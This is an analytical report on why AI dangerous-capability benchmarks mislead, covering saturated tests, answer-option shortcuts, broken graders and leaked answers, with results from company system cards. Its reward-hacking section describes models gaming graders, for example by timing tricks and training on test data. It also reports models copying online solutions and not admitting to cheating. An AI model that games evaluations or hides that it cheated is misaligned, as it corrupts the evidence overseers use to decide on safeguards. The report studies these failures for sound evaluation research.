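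On VCT, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described the test as saturated because models had outscored the experts. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake. A score of 43.8% would be near the ceiling only if about half the answer key were wrong, which is implausible given how carefully the questions were reviewed.

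VCT therefore still had plenty of room to measure improvement, although o3 had scored almost twice the experts' average and would have passed a cut-off set at that average. The amount of room left also depends on the question format, because models score lower on VCT when they must select every correct statement from a list than when they pick a single answer or write a free response.

Outscoring experts would matter little if the questions were unrelated to real risk, and Ho and Berg think the tests differ in how relevant they are. They consider VCT much more informative than the others because it targets practical knowledge that people seldom write down. They compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz. In LAB-Bench, models must find errors that the test's writers planted in published lab procedures, and Ho and Berg object that an attacker could look up the correct version.

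Ho and Berg think a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous". Sceptics of AI-assisted biological attacks stress hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which written questions do not measure well. Ho and Berg reply that virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, even though the tests did not provide strong evidence that the model could help an amateur build a weapon.

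SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed VCT, launched a public dashboard in 2026 covering more than three years of results from nine companies. According to the dashboard, leading models have passed the human experts and scores are still rising. A SecureBio researcher, in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, called many of the biology tests "pretty much saturated". VCT scores were still rising in 2026, when SecureBio recorded a new top score from a model that had not yet been released.

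New tests can come out too late to serve as an expert-level cut-off. *ABC-Bench* (2026) introduced a test in which models work as agents on tasks that combine biology with software. Major developers use it, but leading models already matched or exceeded the experts on it by the time the paper came out.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed analysis from the research organisation RAND, applied item response theory to biology tests and found that many tasks no longer provide useful information about the best models. A group of hard tasks still does, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. Item response theory predicts this pattern for a test with a wide range of difficulty. An overall score can therefore hide the most important changes. If 160 of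 200 items are easy for every leading model and a new model raises its success rate on the other 40 from 30% to 60%, its total score rises by only six points.

Refusals complicate these comparisons. On two of SecureBio's other biology tests, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, but they scored higher on the questions they answered than the model that set the VCT record. Counting refusals as wrong answers could push two of the most capable models out of a leaderboard's top five. If refusals were ignored, the models would be compared on different questions, and the ones that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 answered might be easier. A developer can avoid most of this problem by testing a helpful-only version of its own model, but an outside group that compares many companies' models usually cannot.

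### Bunched scores and cut-offs

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites the survey's finding in a discussion of tests that help to identify models needing stronger safeguards. The finding is relevant, but it doesn't show that half of those tests have stopped working. The survey covered different tests, and it measured whether they can tell the best models apart, while a developer using a rule-out test wants to know whether one model is below a cut-off.

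Those questions can have opposite answers. If the top five models scored between 38% and 40% on a 400-item test with a cut-off of 60%, the survey's index would be 0.98, which is very high. Yet the best model would be about eight standard errors below the cut-off, so the test could still support a rule-out argument if it were otherwise sound. VCT in 2025 was the reverse case, because its scale had plenty of room left but a cut-off at the expert average was no longer useful.

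*EvalSafetyGap* interprets the survey as showing that bunched scores weaken conclusions based on small differences in score but don't make a test invalid. Akhtar and colleagues themselves regard saturation as neutral, since it may mean that models have mastered the task. Mastery would be good news on most benchmarks, but on a test of dangerous capability it would be a reason for stronger safeguards. High scores on such a test would be a false alarm if they came from leaked answers or badly made items. The index would be the same in both cases, so a developer has to examine the items and the models' answers to tell which it has.

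Akhtar and Reuel argue that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation may be especially vulnerable, because regulators often cannot update the lists as fast as the tests become outdated. A company policy that ties a capability threshold to one score on one test has the same weakness. If Epoch AI's estimate of one to three years holds for release tests, a developer should start work on a test's replacement at about the time it adopts the test.

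## Experiments on answering multiple-choice items without knowledge

Choice-only tests measure how often a model picks the right answer when it is shown the options but not the question. If the options give no clue to the answer, a model should score about 25% on four-option items.

### WMDP-Bio with the questions hidden

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three open models the answer choices, but not the questions, for the 1,273 biology items in WMDP. They were studying whether removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data keeps a model ignorant of the subject, so they needed a test that ignorant models would fail. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Memorised answers probably don't explain the highest score, because Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

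All three models chose the correct answer on 405 items, or 31.8% of the test. Three random guessers would all be right on about 20 items, and three models with these scores would all be right on about 179 if their successes were independent, so the models tended to succeed on the same items. O'Brien and colleagues labeled the 405 items exploitable and the other 868 robust. They then showed the full items, including the questions, to a model they had trained on unfiltered data. It scored 73.3% on the exploitable items and 43.2% on the robust ones.

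A model that answered the 405 exploitable items correctly from the options alone and guessed on the rest would score 31.8% + (68.2% × 0.25), or about 49%. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% overall, only about four points higher. Its 43.2% on the robust items is well above chance, which shows some knowledge of biology, but that knowledge is hard to detect from the overall score.

The robust set still contains clues, because an item stayed in if even one of the three models missed it. Llama 3.3's score implies that it got about 291 of the 868 items, roughly a third, right without seeing the questions.

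The length of an option can be a clue to the correct answer. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* that the longest option was correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio items. O'Brien and colleagues found 46%, perhaps because they measured length or handled ties differently. Options such as "All of the above" were also correct most of the time. A small Google model, gemma-2b-it, scored 44.0% on the full test, about the same as always picking the longest option.

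Farrell and colleagues wanted to use only items that the model answered from knowledge, so they tested each item with its options in all 24 possible orders. The model was right every time on 172 items. On 39 of those, it was still right in all 24 orders when they hid the question. Answering an item correctly in every order is therefore not proof of knowledge.

### Effects on cut-offs and comparisons

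Clues like these let a model reach a cut-off with less knowledge than the developer intended. The table shows how much less, assuming that a model either answers each item correctly from knowledge or guesses at random among four options. The last column also assumes that the model answers all 405 exploitable items correctly from clues.

| Cut-off score | Items a model must know if there are no clues | Robust items it must know if clues give away the other 405 |
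|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 2% |
| 60% | 47% | 22% |
| 70% | 60% | 41% |
| 80% | 73% | 61% |
| 90% | 87% | 80% |

At a cut-off of 50%, almost any model that can use the clues will set off a false alarm. The clues matter much less at 90%, because a model with that overall score must have answered at least 85% of the robust items correctly, even if it got every exploitable item right. The 405 exploitable items therefore can't explain why the best models score near the maximum, although weaker clues in the other 868 might still help them.

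Developers also use WMDP-Bio to compare models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares CWM, a coding model, with three others. CWM scored 78.1% on WMDP-Bio and the others scored between 83.2% and 86.4%, which supports the report's conclusion that CWM performs on par with or below similar open models.

If all the models got the 405 exploitable items right, those items would shrink the differences between them, and the 8.3-point gap between CWM and the top scorer, Llama 4 Maverick, would be about 12 points on the robust items. But part of the gap could also come from Maverick being better at using clues to the answers. If Maverick got all the exploitable items right and CWM only 74% of them, the two would tie on the robust items. This is consistent with the overall scores but unlikely, since a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 89% of the exploitable items right. Reporting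 scores on the two sets separately would show how much of the gap comes from each.

### Whether inferring the answer counts as knowledge

A correct answer in a choice-only test may come from knowledge of the subject, in which case the item still measures at least part of what it is meant to measure. For example, if the four options are that whales are fish, that they breathe through gills, that they lay eggs and that they nurse their young, anyone who knows about whales can pick the last one without seeing the question.

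In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) looked for evidence of this in models' written reasoning. They gave 12 models 1,000 items from each of three general tests, with and without the questions. All 12 scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Step-by-step reasoning improved choice-only scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test.

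The researchers then sorted 180 pieces of reasoning on ARC by strategy. Models sometimes relied on superficial cues, such as one number looking "messier" than the others. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question and chose the right answer, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose the wrong answer, its guess matched only 9% and 13% of the time. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but this reasoning passed three standard checks. In one check, the researchers planted an obvious cue in the options, and the models mentioned it.

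This distinction greatly changes the estimate of how many items are faulty. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that flags an item as having a shortcut only if strong models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer from those options does not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, models could answer 83% of items without the question, but only 6% were flagged. Across 12 general tests, the share of flagged items ranged from 4% to 23%, and removing them left the ranking of ten models unchanged. These shares are approximate because the tool's best automated judge agreed with human labels on about 82% of items.

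The 12 tests did not include WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues counted any item that all three models answered correctly without seeing the question, so their 405 items probably include some that the models solved using knowledge of biology.

Their filtering experiment supports the same conclusion. They removed documents containing biology terms on a blocklist, about 8% of the main training data, and trained the model again. Its score on the exploitable items fell from 73.3% to 49.1%, though it should have barely changed if those items required no biology. Its score on the robust items fell from 43.2% to 34.7%. Both drops removed about half the model's margin over guessing. The model could see the questions, so the exploitable items may simply have been easier to answer in the ordinary way, but knowing biology clearly helped with them.

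Multiple-choice items can also contain clues that need little or no knowledge to use. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick correct options without ever seeing a question, then tested it on new items. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam on which guessing would give 10%. Before this training, it scored 23% from the options alone. The extra 18 points probably come from learning how correct options tend to look, since a few thousand sets of options would teach it little about law or chemistry. On GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of a common-sense test, the trained model scored 93%. These results prove that the clues exist, but not that an ordinary model uses them when it can also see the question.

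Which knowledge the model used matters for a release decision. Someone with a general biology degree could rule out three bad options without knowing the specialised fact the item was meant to test. An attacker asking for help would not supply four options that include the right one, so the model would have to produce the answer itself.

### Taking the options away

O'Brien and colleagues made a "cloze" version of WMDP-Bio that never shows the model the answer options together. A program gives the model the question, measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers separately, adjusts for length and selects the most probable. Random guessing still scores 25%. They left out 197 items that only make sense with the options in view, such as those with "All of the above", and kept 1,076.

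| Model | All items | Exploitable | Robust | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |

Scores fell by 8 to 10 points on the robust set and by 16 to 26 points on the cloze version. Llama 3.1 led Tulu-3 on the full test but trailed it on the cloze version, though each gap is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance.

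The choice of test version also affects how well filtering seems to work. On the standard version, which includes all the items, the filtered model scored 39.9%, 15 points above chance, so it appeared to have kept more than half of what the unfiltered model knew. On the cloze version, filtered models scored no better than chance. The cloze result isn't necessarily more accurate, because the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on that version. But a developer who saw only the standard score would think filtering had removed much less knowledge than the cloze score suggests.

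The same problem affects unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model after training. If a model that scored 80% lost all its knowledge of biology but could still use the clues, its score would fall to about 49%, rather than the 25% expected from guessing. The score can also fall because the model starts favouring one letter. Farrell and colleagues tested a common unlearning method and found that the altered model picked option A on 62% of items, up from 25%. Such a model may do badly even if it still has the knowledge, so its low score could be falsely reassuring.

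Newer models still do much better when they can see the options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 12 models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 2,576 medical exam questions. The models averaged 82.3% with the options visible and 50.9% when they had to write their own answers, which another model compared with the answer key. Every model lost at least about 24 points, and the two specialised medical models lost the most, 37.6 and 40.0 points.

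Lucky guesses account for only about 6 points of the 31-point drop, under the same assumption as in the table of cut-offs. The rest is partly because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, and partly because the options let a model eliminate wrong answers or use clues. Some of the drop may also be because the researchers kept all the questions, including any that are unclear without the options, so the drop is an upper estimate of how much the options helped.

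The answer options also made models look more alike. Larger models led smaller ones from the same company by 10.1 points with the options and by 13.4 points without them. On a biology test, a similar effect would make a new model look closer in ability to its predecessor than it is.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed the models only the options and had them reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of items, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9% and the weakest model on 9.3%. Some successes may come from contamination and others from inference, and a match doesn't show which. Models scored 7.4 points higher on items they could reconstruct, but every model answered most items correctly without being able to reconstruct the question. Familiarity with the questions can therefore explain only a small part of the scores.

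Multiple-choice tests mostly err by overstating what a model can do, which is the safer error when a test is meant to rule out a capability. Chandak and colleagues compared a model's multiple-choice results on hard mathematics problems with its written answers to the same problems. In 85% of the cases where the two disagreed, the model had picked the right option but could not produce the right answer without the options.

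### Worked examples, option order and wording

Some cues come from the way testers present an item. To isolate them, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built NonsenseQA, a test of 1,000 questions made of random words. Each question has four random-word options, and the researchers chose one at random as the "correct" answer. Knowledge doesn't help, so a model should score about 25%. Yet some of the 13 open models they tested had median scores above 95%, and none averaged below 40%.

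The models were copying a pattern. Each prompt included five example questions with answers before the test question, a common practice in testing. The researchers moved the correct answer to the same position in the examples and the test question, so if the answer to all five examples was A, the next answer was also A. Some models' reasoning referred to the earlier answers. When the researchers replaced the letters with dashes and had the models write out their chosen option, median scores fell by 12.5 to 52 points, though a few models still scored around 50%.

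NonsenseQA shows that models will follow such a pattern when they have nothing else to go on, but it doesn't show that this inflates scores on real tests. On ordinary tests, the switch to dashes and written answers barely changed average scores, but it cut their variation between answer positions to about a third of what it had been. A tester can avoid most of the problem by varying the position of the correct answer or leaving out the examples.

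Option order can also change individual answers with little effect on the total score. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) gave a commercial model each WMDP item four times, rotating the options. The model changed its answer on 10.6% of the biology items and 37.4% of the cybersecurity items. When they repeated the items without reordering the options, it changed its answer on 2.4% and 9.2%. Overall accuracy varied by no more than 1.3 points between rotations. A single run is therefore more reliable for the total score than for identifying which items the model knows.

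The same model scored 80.1% on a reworded version of the biology test with 811 items and 85.2% on the original. The rewording may have removed clues, made the items harder, or both.

Badly written items can lower scores too. BenchMarker checks items against 19 rules that educators use, such as having only one correct answer and stating the problem clearly in the question. Balepur and colleagues found that ten models averaged 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 83% on the others. In one MMLU-Pro item, the correct answer was "zero", but an option marked wrong, "does not change", meant the same thing. Removing items with several writing errors moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, whereas removing shortcuts moved none. Like wrong answer keys, such errors can keep a capable model below the cut-off.

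A deliberate change of format can do the same. In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, Ivanov and Volkov (2025) tried to make old tests harder by presenting two questions at once and requiring a combined answer. Across eight models, the drop in WMDP-Bio scores ranged from about 1% for Mistral Large to somewhere between 23% and 32% for GPT-4o mini. The paper's charts are inconsistent about whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original score. Training GPT-4o mini on paired chemistry questions reduced its drop on the biology pairs by about a quarter, so part of the difficulty was the unfamiliar format.

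In a second experiment, Ivanov and Volkov added city names as extra wrong options. With six cities added to the original four options, scores fell by 9% to 13% of their original value, and with 22 added, by 11% to 17%. Nobody who knew the biology would choose a city, so the lower scores are not evidence of less knowledge. Ivanov and Volkov expected reasoning models to be less affected. They propose both changes as ways to keep using saturated tests. The changes may help to rank models, but they are risky in a rule-out test, because a model could fall below its old cut-off because of the format and still answer a user's plain question correctly.

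## Audits of faulty, leaked and exploited tasks

Agent tasks don't list answer options, so agents can't use the shortcuts found in multiple-choice items, but the tasks have other flaws. A grader may accept bad work or reject good work, and the answer may be available to the agent on the internet, in files left in the test environment or in its training data.

Such loopholes are common. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that all four agent benchmarks used to test the Laguna models were vulnerable, through either web searches or a stored code history that contained the solution. The developers removed the history, screened their runs and found no significant cheating. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) lists recurring flaws of this kind and warns that combining them can make an exploit easier and more widely usable.

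A test with a loophole can still produce a valid score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) separates three questions: whether the test offered a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the score still supports the claim about the agent's ability. A score can mislead even when the agent did nothing unusual, because the grader may be wrong.

### Graders that reject correct work

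SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent sees the problem description and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its work. OpenAI tracks this kind of coding skill under its Preparedness Framework, and AI-research suites rely on similar automatic grading, although the benchmark does not directly measure a dangerous ability.

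OpenAI had already screened SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems and the company kept 500. Top scores rose quickly at first, but then only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had serious faults.

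In 35.5% of the sample, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test looked for a function name that the description never mentioned, so it would crash on most valid solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one original fix addressed three bugs, but the agent's description covered only one. A further 5.1% had other faults.

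The 59.4% applies only to the benchmark's hard problems. If no agent could pass the 82 faulty problems and the other 418 were sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score. The audit was also better at finding overly strict tests than lax ones, because lax tests show up among the problems a model passes, which OpenAI did not sample.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Reviewers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

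The best models scored 80.3% on this set. If 30% of the tasks were broken and no model could pass them, the top score would be about 70%, so the models must have passed many broken tasks. Lax tests were the main fault in only 4% to 9% of tasks, too few to explain the whole difference. Models probably passed the other broken tasks by guessing unstated requirements or remembering the original code.

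### Leaked answers

OpenAI found direct evidence that models had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the solution and could try different prompts over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away in the strong cases. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

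The effect on scores is uncertain because OpenAI published examples rather than a count, but it could be large. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the top score had risen in six months. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which software version had introduced it. A task with an overly strict grader can end up testing memory, because remembering the original fix may be the only realistic way to pass.

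Answers can also leak during the test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found agents looking up published solutions to Cybench tasks, and once found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file. CAISI distinguishes this from training data contamination because it can happen even when a test is newer than the model. Keeping a test out of training data therefore doesn't stop an agent with internet access from finding the answers.

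In a 2025 passage quoted by The Stack, Anthropic reported a small amount of leakage in some of its biology tests of work with pathogen data. The tests were meant to measure tool use and long-term reasoning, but models could score very highly by searching the literature or recalling what they had read.

### Reward hacking and screening

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two reward hacks that the company had not seen before in its AI-research tests. In one task, the model had to make a training program run faster, and the grader timed a particular call. The model moved all the relevant computation into a function that ran outside that call, so the timed part only looked up the result. In the other task, which was to build a forecasting system, the model found the test data that the grader would use and trained the system on it.

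Anthropic's testing software checks every transcript for cheating, refusals, and problems with tools or the test environment. The company excluded runs that failed validation, and people reviewed every run with a top score. The hacks did not affect the release decision, because models had already passed most of the suite's cut-offs and Anthropic no longer used the suite to rule anything out. Either hack could have caused a false alarm on a suite still used for that purpose.

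Successful cheating was rare in CAISI's past transcripts. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, used an AI tool to search the transcripts, and people confirmed the successful cases. Agents solved Cybench tasks by finding answers online in 0.3% of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, they looked up newer code in 0.1% of runs and gamed the grader in 0.2%.

The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. Several models had produced the effect the grader checked for without using the intended flaw. The analysis covered only 15 tasks, so a loophole in a single task could add almost seven percentage points to a model's score. The public version's developers have since closed some of its loopholes, and *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates fell.

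All these rates are lower bounds, and CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at attempts by newer models in its own hacking tests, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

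Screening depends on recognising a shortcut in a long record of actions. CAISI found that its AI reviewers recognised shortcuts more reliably when they had the intended solution to compare with. Asking the model whether it cheated is less useful, because models in AISI's experiments did not consistently admit to cheating and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI manually reviews transcripts before publishing capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them, but acknowledges that it can only vouch for what it has been able to detect.

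Cutting off the internet would prevent some leaks but make a test less like a real attack. AISI allows internet access for that reason, and it had a security incident in July 2026 during a test that allowed it.

### A biology scorer with errors in both directions

In one of Anthropic's biology tests, a model must design DNA fragments that would get past the checks DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. A program grades the designs on five criteria for each of ten pathogens. In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it intends to retire the test, having come to doubt that the results were a meaningful guide to whether a design was viable. The automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches and pass designs that would not work biologically.

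Every model Anthropic compared had the maximum score on two of the five criteria, so the test could no longer separate them on those two. Their scores differed on the other three, which concern whether the fragments would assemble as intended, but Anthropic was not confident that those differences would matter in practice.

Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten, far below the "low concern" cut-off, which requires all ten. This result would be reassuring if the scoring program were sound, but the program may have rejected some good designs. The fault did little harm here because Anthropic was already treating the model as though it had crossed the lower of its two biology thresholds.

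The definition of "high concern" also changed. In Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, a model reached that level if it evaded every screening method for at least one pathogen. The September report required a model to meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens on every method. The same model could therefore meet the June definition and fall well short of the September one.

Faults in other biology tests have lowered scores too. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task with a cut-off of 0.80, while the earlier Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earned points, and did not regard it as a loss of ability. The company also found that tool errors had slightly affected its scores for Claude Opus 4.8. It had already dropped a set of short computational biology tasks because of doubts about the instructions and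 scoring.

### Which error matters more

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks and a cut-off of 60. One model can really do 50 of the tasks and another can do 70. The table shows their scores if 20 tasks have graders that reject all correct work, if 20 tasks have leaks or loopholes that both models use, or if the suite has 20 tasks of each kind. In all three cases, the faulty tasks are assumed to be as difficult as the others.

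| State of the suite | Score of the weaker model | Score of the stronger model | Result at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50 | 70 | Both correct |
| 20 overly strict graders | 40 | 56 | Stronger model wrongly cleared |
| 20 leaked or exploitable tasks | 60 | 76 | False alarm for the weaker model |
| 20 of each | 50 | 62 | Both correct, by luck |

Overly strict graders, like wrong answer keys, lower the ceiling, which falls to 80 in the second row. In the last row, the weaker model's score of 50 is exactly right even though 20 of those points came from leaks or loopholes, so a plausible total is no evidence that the tasks are sound.

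As with multiple-choice tests, understating ability is the more dangerous error for a rule-out decision, because it leads the developer to release a capable model without the safeguards it needs (second row). Overstating ability (third row) may only lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards.

Much of the screening for cheating consists of searching successful runs for signs that the model did not earn its score. Scores that are too low are more dangerous, and when an overly strict grader causes them, the evidence is in the failed runs. Anthropic's checks for tool faults and refusals cover some of those runs. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified went further by asking engineers whether the tasks that a strong model kept failing were fair. A developer that wants to rely on a low score needs that kind of audit most when the score is just below the cut-off.

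### Whether an exploit shows ability

Testers also have to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) faced this choice with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when it discarded those runs. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours, beyond what the test suite can measure reliably.

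METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, it still judged that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

Counting an exploit as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task properly, but it may have taken the shortcut only because it was quicker. Counting it as a success assumes that the model could have done the task, and discarding the run can remove the most informative tasks, as happened to METR. For ruling out an ability, the safest approach is to count exploited tasks as successes and check whether the score is still below the cut-off. If it isn't, the developer needs cleaner runs or other evidence to rule the ability out.

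Some exploits are arguably evidence of ability. To move computation out of a timed call, a model must understand the program and how the grader measures it. Hacking skill includes finding routes that the task's designer overlooked, and a real attacker would not care which route was intended. An agent that breaks a grader may also be better at evading the people and software that supervise it.

But exploiting a test often requires a different ability from the one the test is meant to measure. Mythos Preview's forecasting hack showed that the model could find and use hidden data, not that it could forecast without them. A company that wanted to automate research would have no use for such a result. Copying a published Cybench solution shows even less about hacking ability. GPT-4o, a much older model, passed at least one CVE-Bench task by a crude method that required no knowledge of the flaw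 being tested.

How often a model tries to cheat is also a poor measure of its general ability. AISI found no clear relationship between the two, and it thinks training methods strongly influence how often models try. Successful cheating may depend more on skill. In CAISI's records, only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the most capable models it had tested, solved Cybench tasks by finding answers online, but there were just four such cases.

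## Test results in company safety reports, 2025 to 2026

AI companies usually publish a safety report, called a system card, when they release a model. It includes the model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic issued new cards every month or two for much of 2026 and ran several of the same tests each time, so readers can follow one test through successive models and see when it stopped being useful.

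Anthropic's most capable models come in two versions. Fable is public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available to vetted organisations. Both use the same underlying model, so a score for Mythos 5.1 also shows what Fable 5.1 could do without its safeguards. Mythos Preview came first, in April 2026, and only selected partners could use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the newest pair on November 9. Opus is a separate, cheaper line.

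For its biology tests, Anthropic runs several versions of a model saved during training, including a helpful-only one, and reports the best score. This is the cautious choice for a rule-out test, but the score may come from a version that customers never use.

### Biology

Anthropic calls its cut-offs "benchmarks of notable capability". The cut-off on VCT is 0.221, the experts' average score. The company also uses two long-form virology tasks, in which an agent has to plan complicated laboratory work from beginning to end. The cut-off on both is 0.80.

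| Model and date of card | VCT (cut-off 0.221) | Long-form Task 1 (cut-off 0.80) | Long-form Task 2 (cut-off 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 0.483 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 0.574 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Every model in the table scored more than twice the VCT cut-off. OpenAI's o3 had already exceeded it in 2025, and Anthropic has not raised it since, so the cut-off no longer distinguishes between leading models.

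VCT scores rose by 9 points between February and April, then by less than 1 point by September, leaving them around 58%. This slowdown can't be explained by the shrinking of gaps that item response theory predicts near the maximum score, because a test is most sensitive around 50% and almost as sensitive at 58%. The highest achievable score is also well above 58%, unless about 40% of the answer key is wrong. The models may have improved little at what the remaining questions require, or some of those questions may have faults that no model can overcome.

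Updating the test software changed scores more than five months of model progress did. Before September, Anthropic updated its version of VCT so that newer models could use their settings for longer reasoning. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old software and 0.55 on the new, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers the two versions equivalent and does not think the differences reflect a real change in dangerous capability.

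The test's size supports that view. VCT has 322 questions, so a score near 0.58 has a standard error of almost 3 points, and shifts of 3 or 4 points are unremarkable. Yet people can easily find reasons for such small differences. In July, the blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology, and suggested that virology consists of separate steps that don't need a very large model. The lead disappeared a few weeks later, at least on VCT.

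Which of two models scores higher makes no difference when both are far above the cut-off, but it could matter if a developer used the scores to decide whether a new model was different enough from the last one to need a full assessment. Opus 5 would have looked better than Mythos 5 on the old software and worse on the new software.

Scores on Task 1 have stayed close to the cut-off. Opus 4.6 scored just below it, Mythos Preview just above, Mythos 5 below at 0.77, and Mythos 5.1 above. A developer relying on this task alone would have reversed its finding three times across these four models. Anthropic traced the 0.77 to shorter answers, so the differences may reflect how thoroughly a model writes up its plan. Scores on Task 2 have all been above its cut-off, but they fell from 0.94 in April to 0.87 in September, while Anthropic's other evidence suggested modest gains.

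Mythos 5.1 clearly failed only one automated test for known biological weapons, the DNA-screening test that Anthropic intends to retire. In April, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did worse on this test than Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, although it was stronger on the other biology tests. A real weakness could explain this pattern, but so could a test that sometimes marks good work as bad.

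Anthropic has separate tests for its higher biology threshold, which covers help with weapons that do not yet exist. One comes from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The model receives a small set of measurements on RNA sequences, predicts how other sequences will score and proposes new ones. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same exercise to 57 top performers in the American job market. The data are unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

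This test has two cut-offs. A model passes the lower one if its average over eight attempts beats 75% of the human participants, and the higher one if its average beats the best participant. Mythos Preview passed the lower cut-off on both prediction and design but did not reach the higher one on either. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had also passed the lower cut-off. One attempt at prediction beat the best human, but the higher cut-off applies to the average.

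The original measures no longer separate recent models well, so Anthropic has added two that do, including accuracy on the best 5% of sequences. It still applies the cut-offs to the original measures because Dyno used them to score and reward the human participants. This keeps the comparison with people fair, but it means the cut-offs rely on the measures that are worst at telling new models apart.

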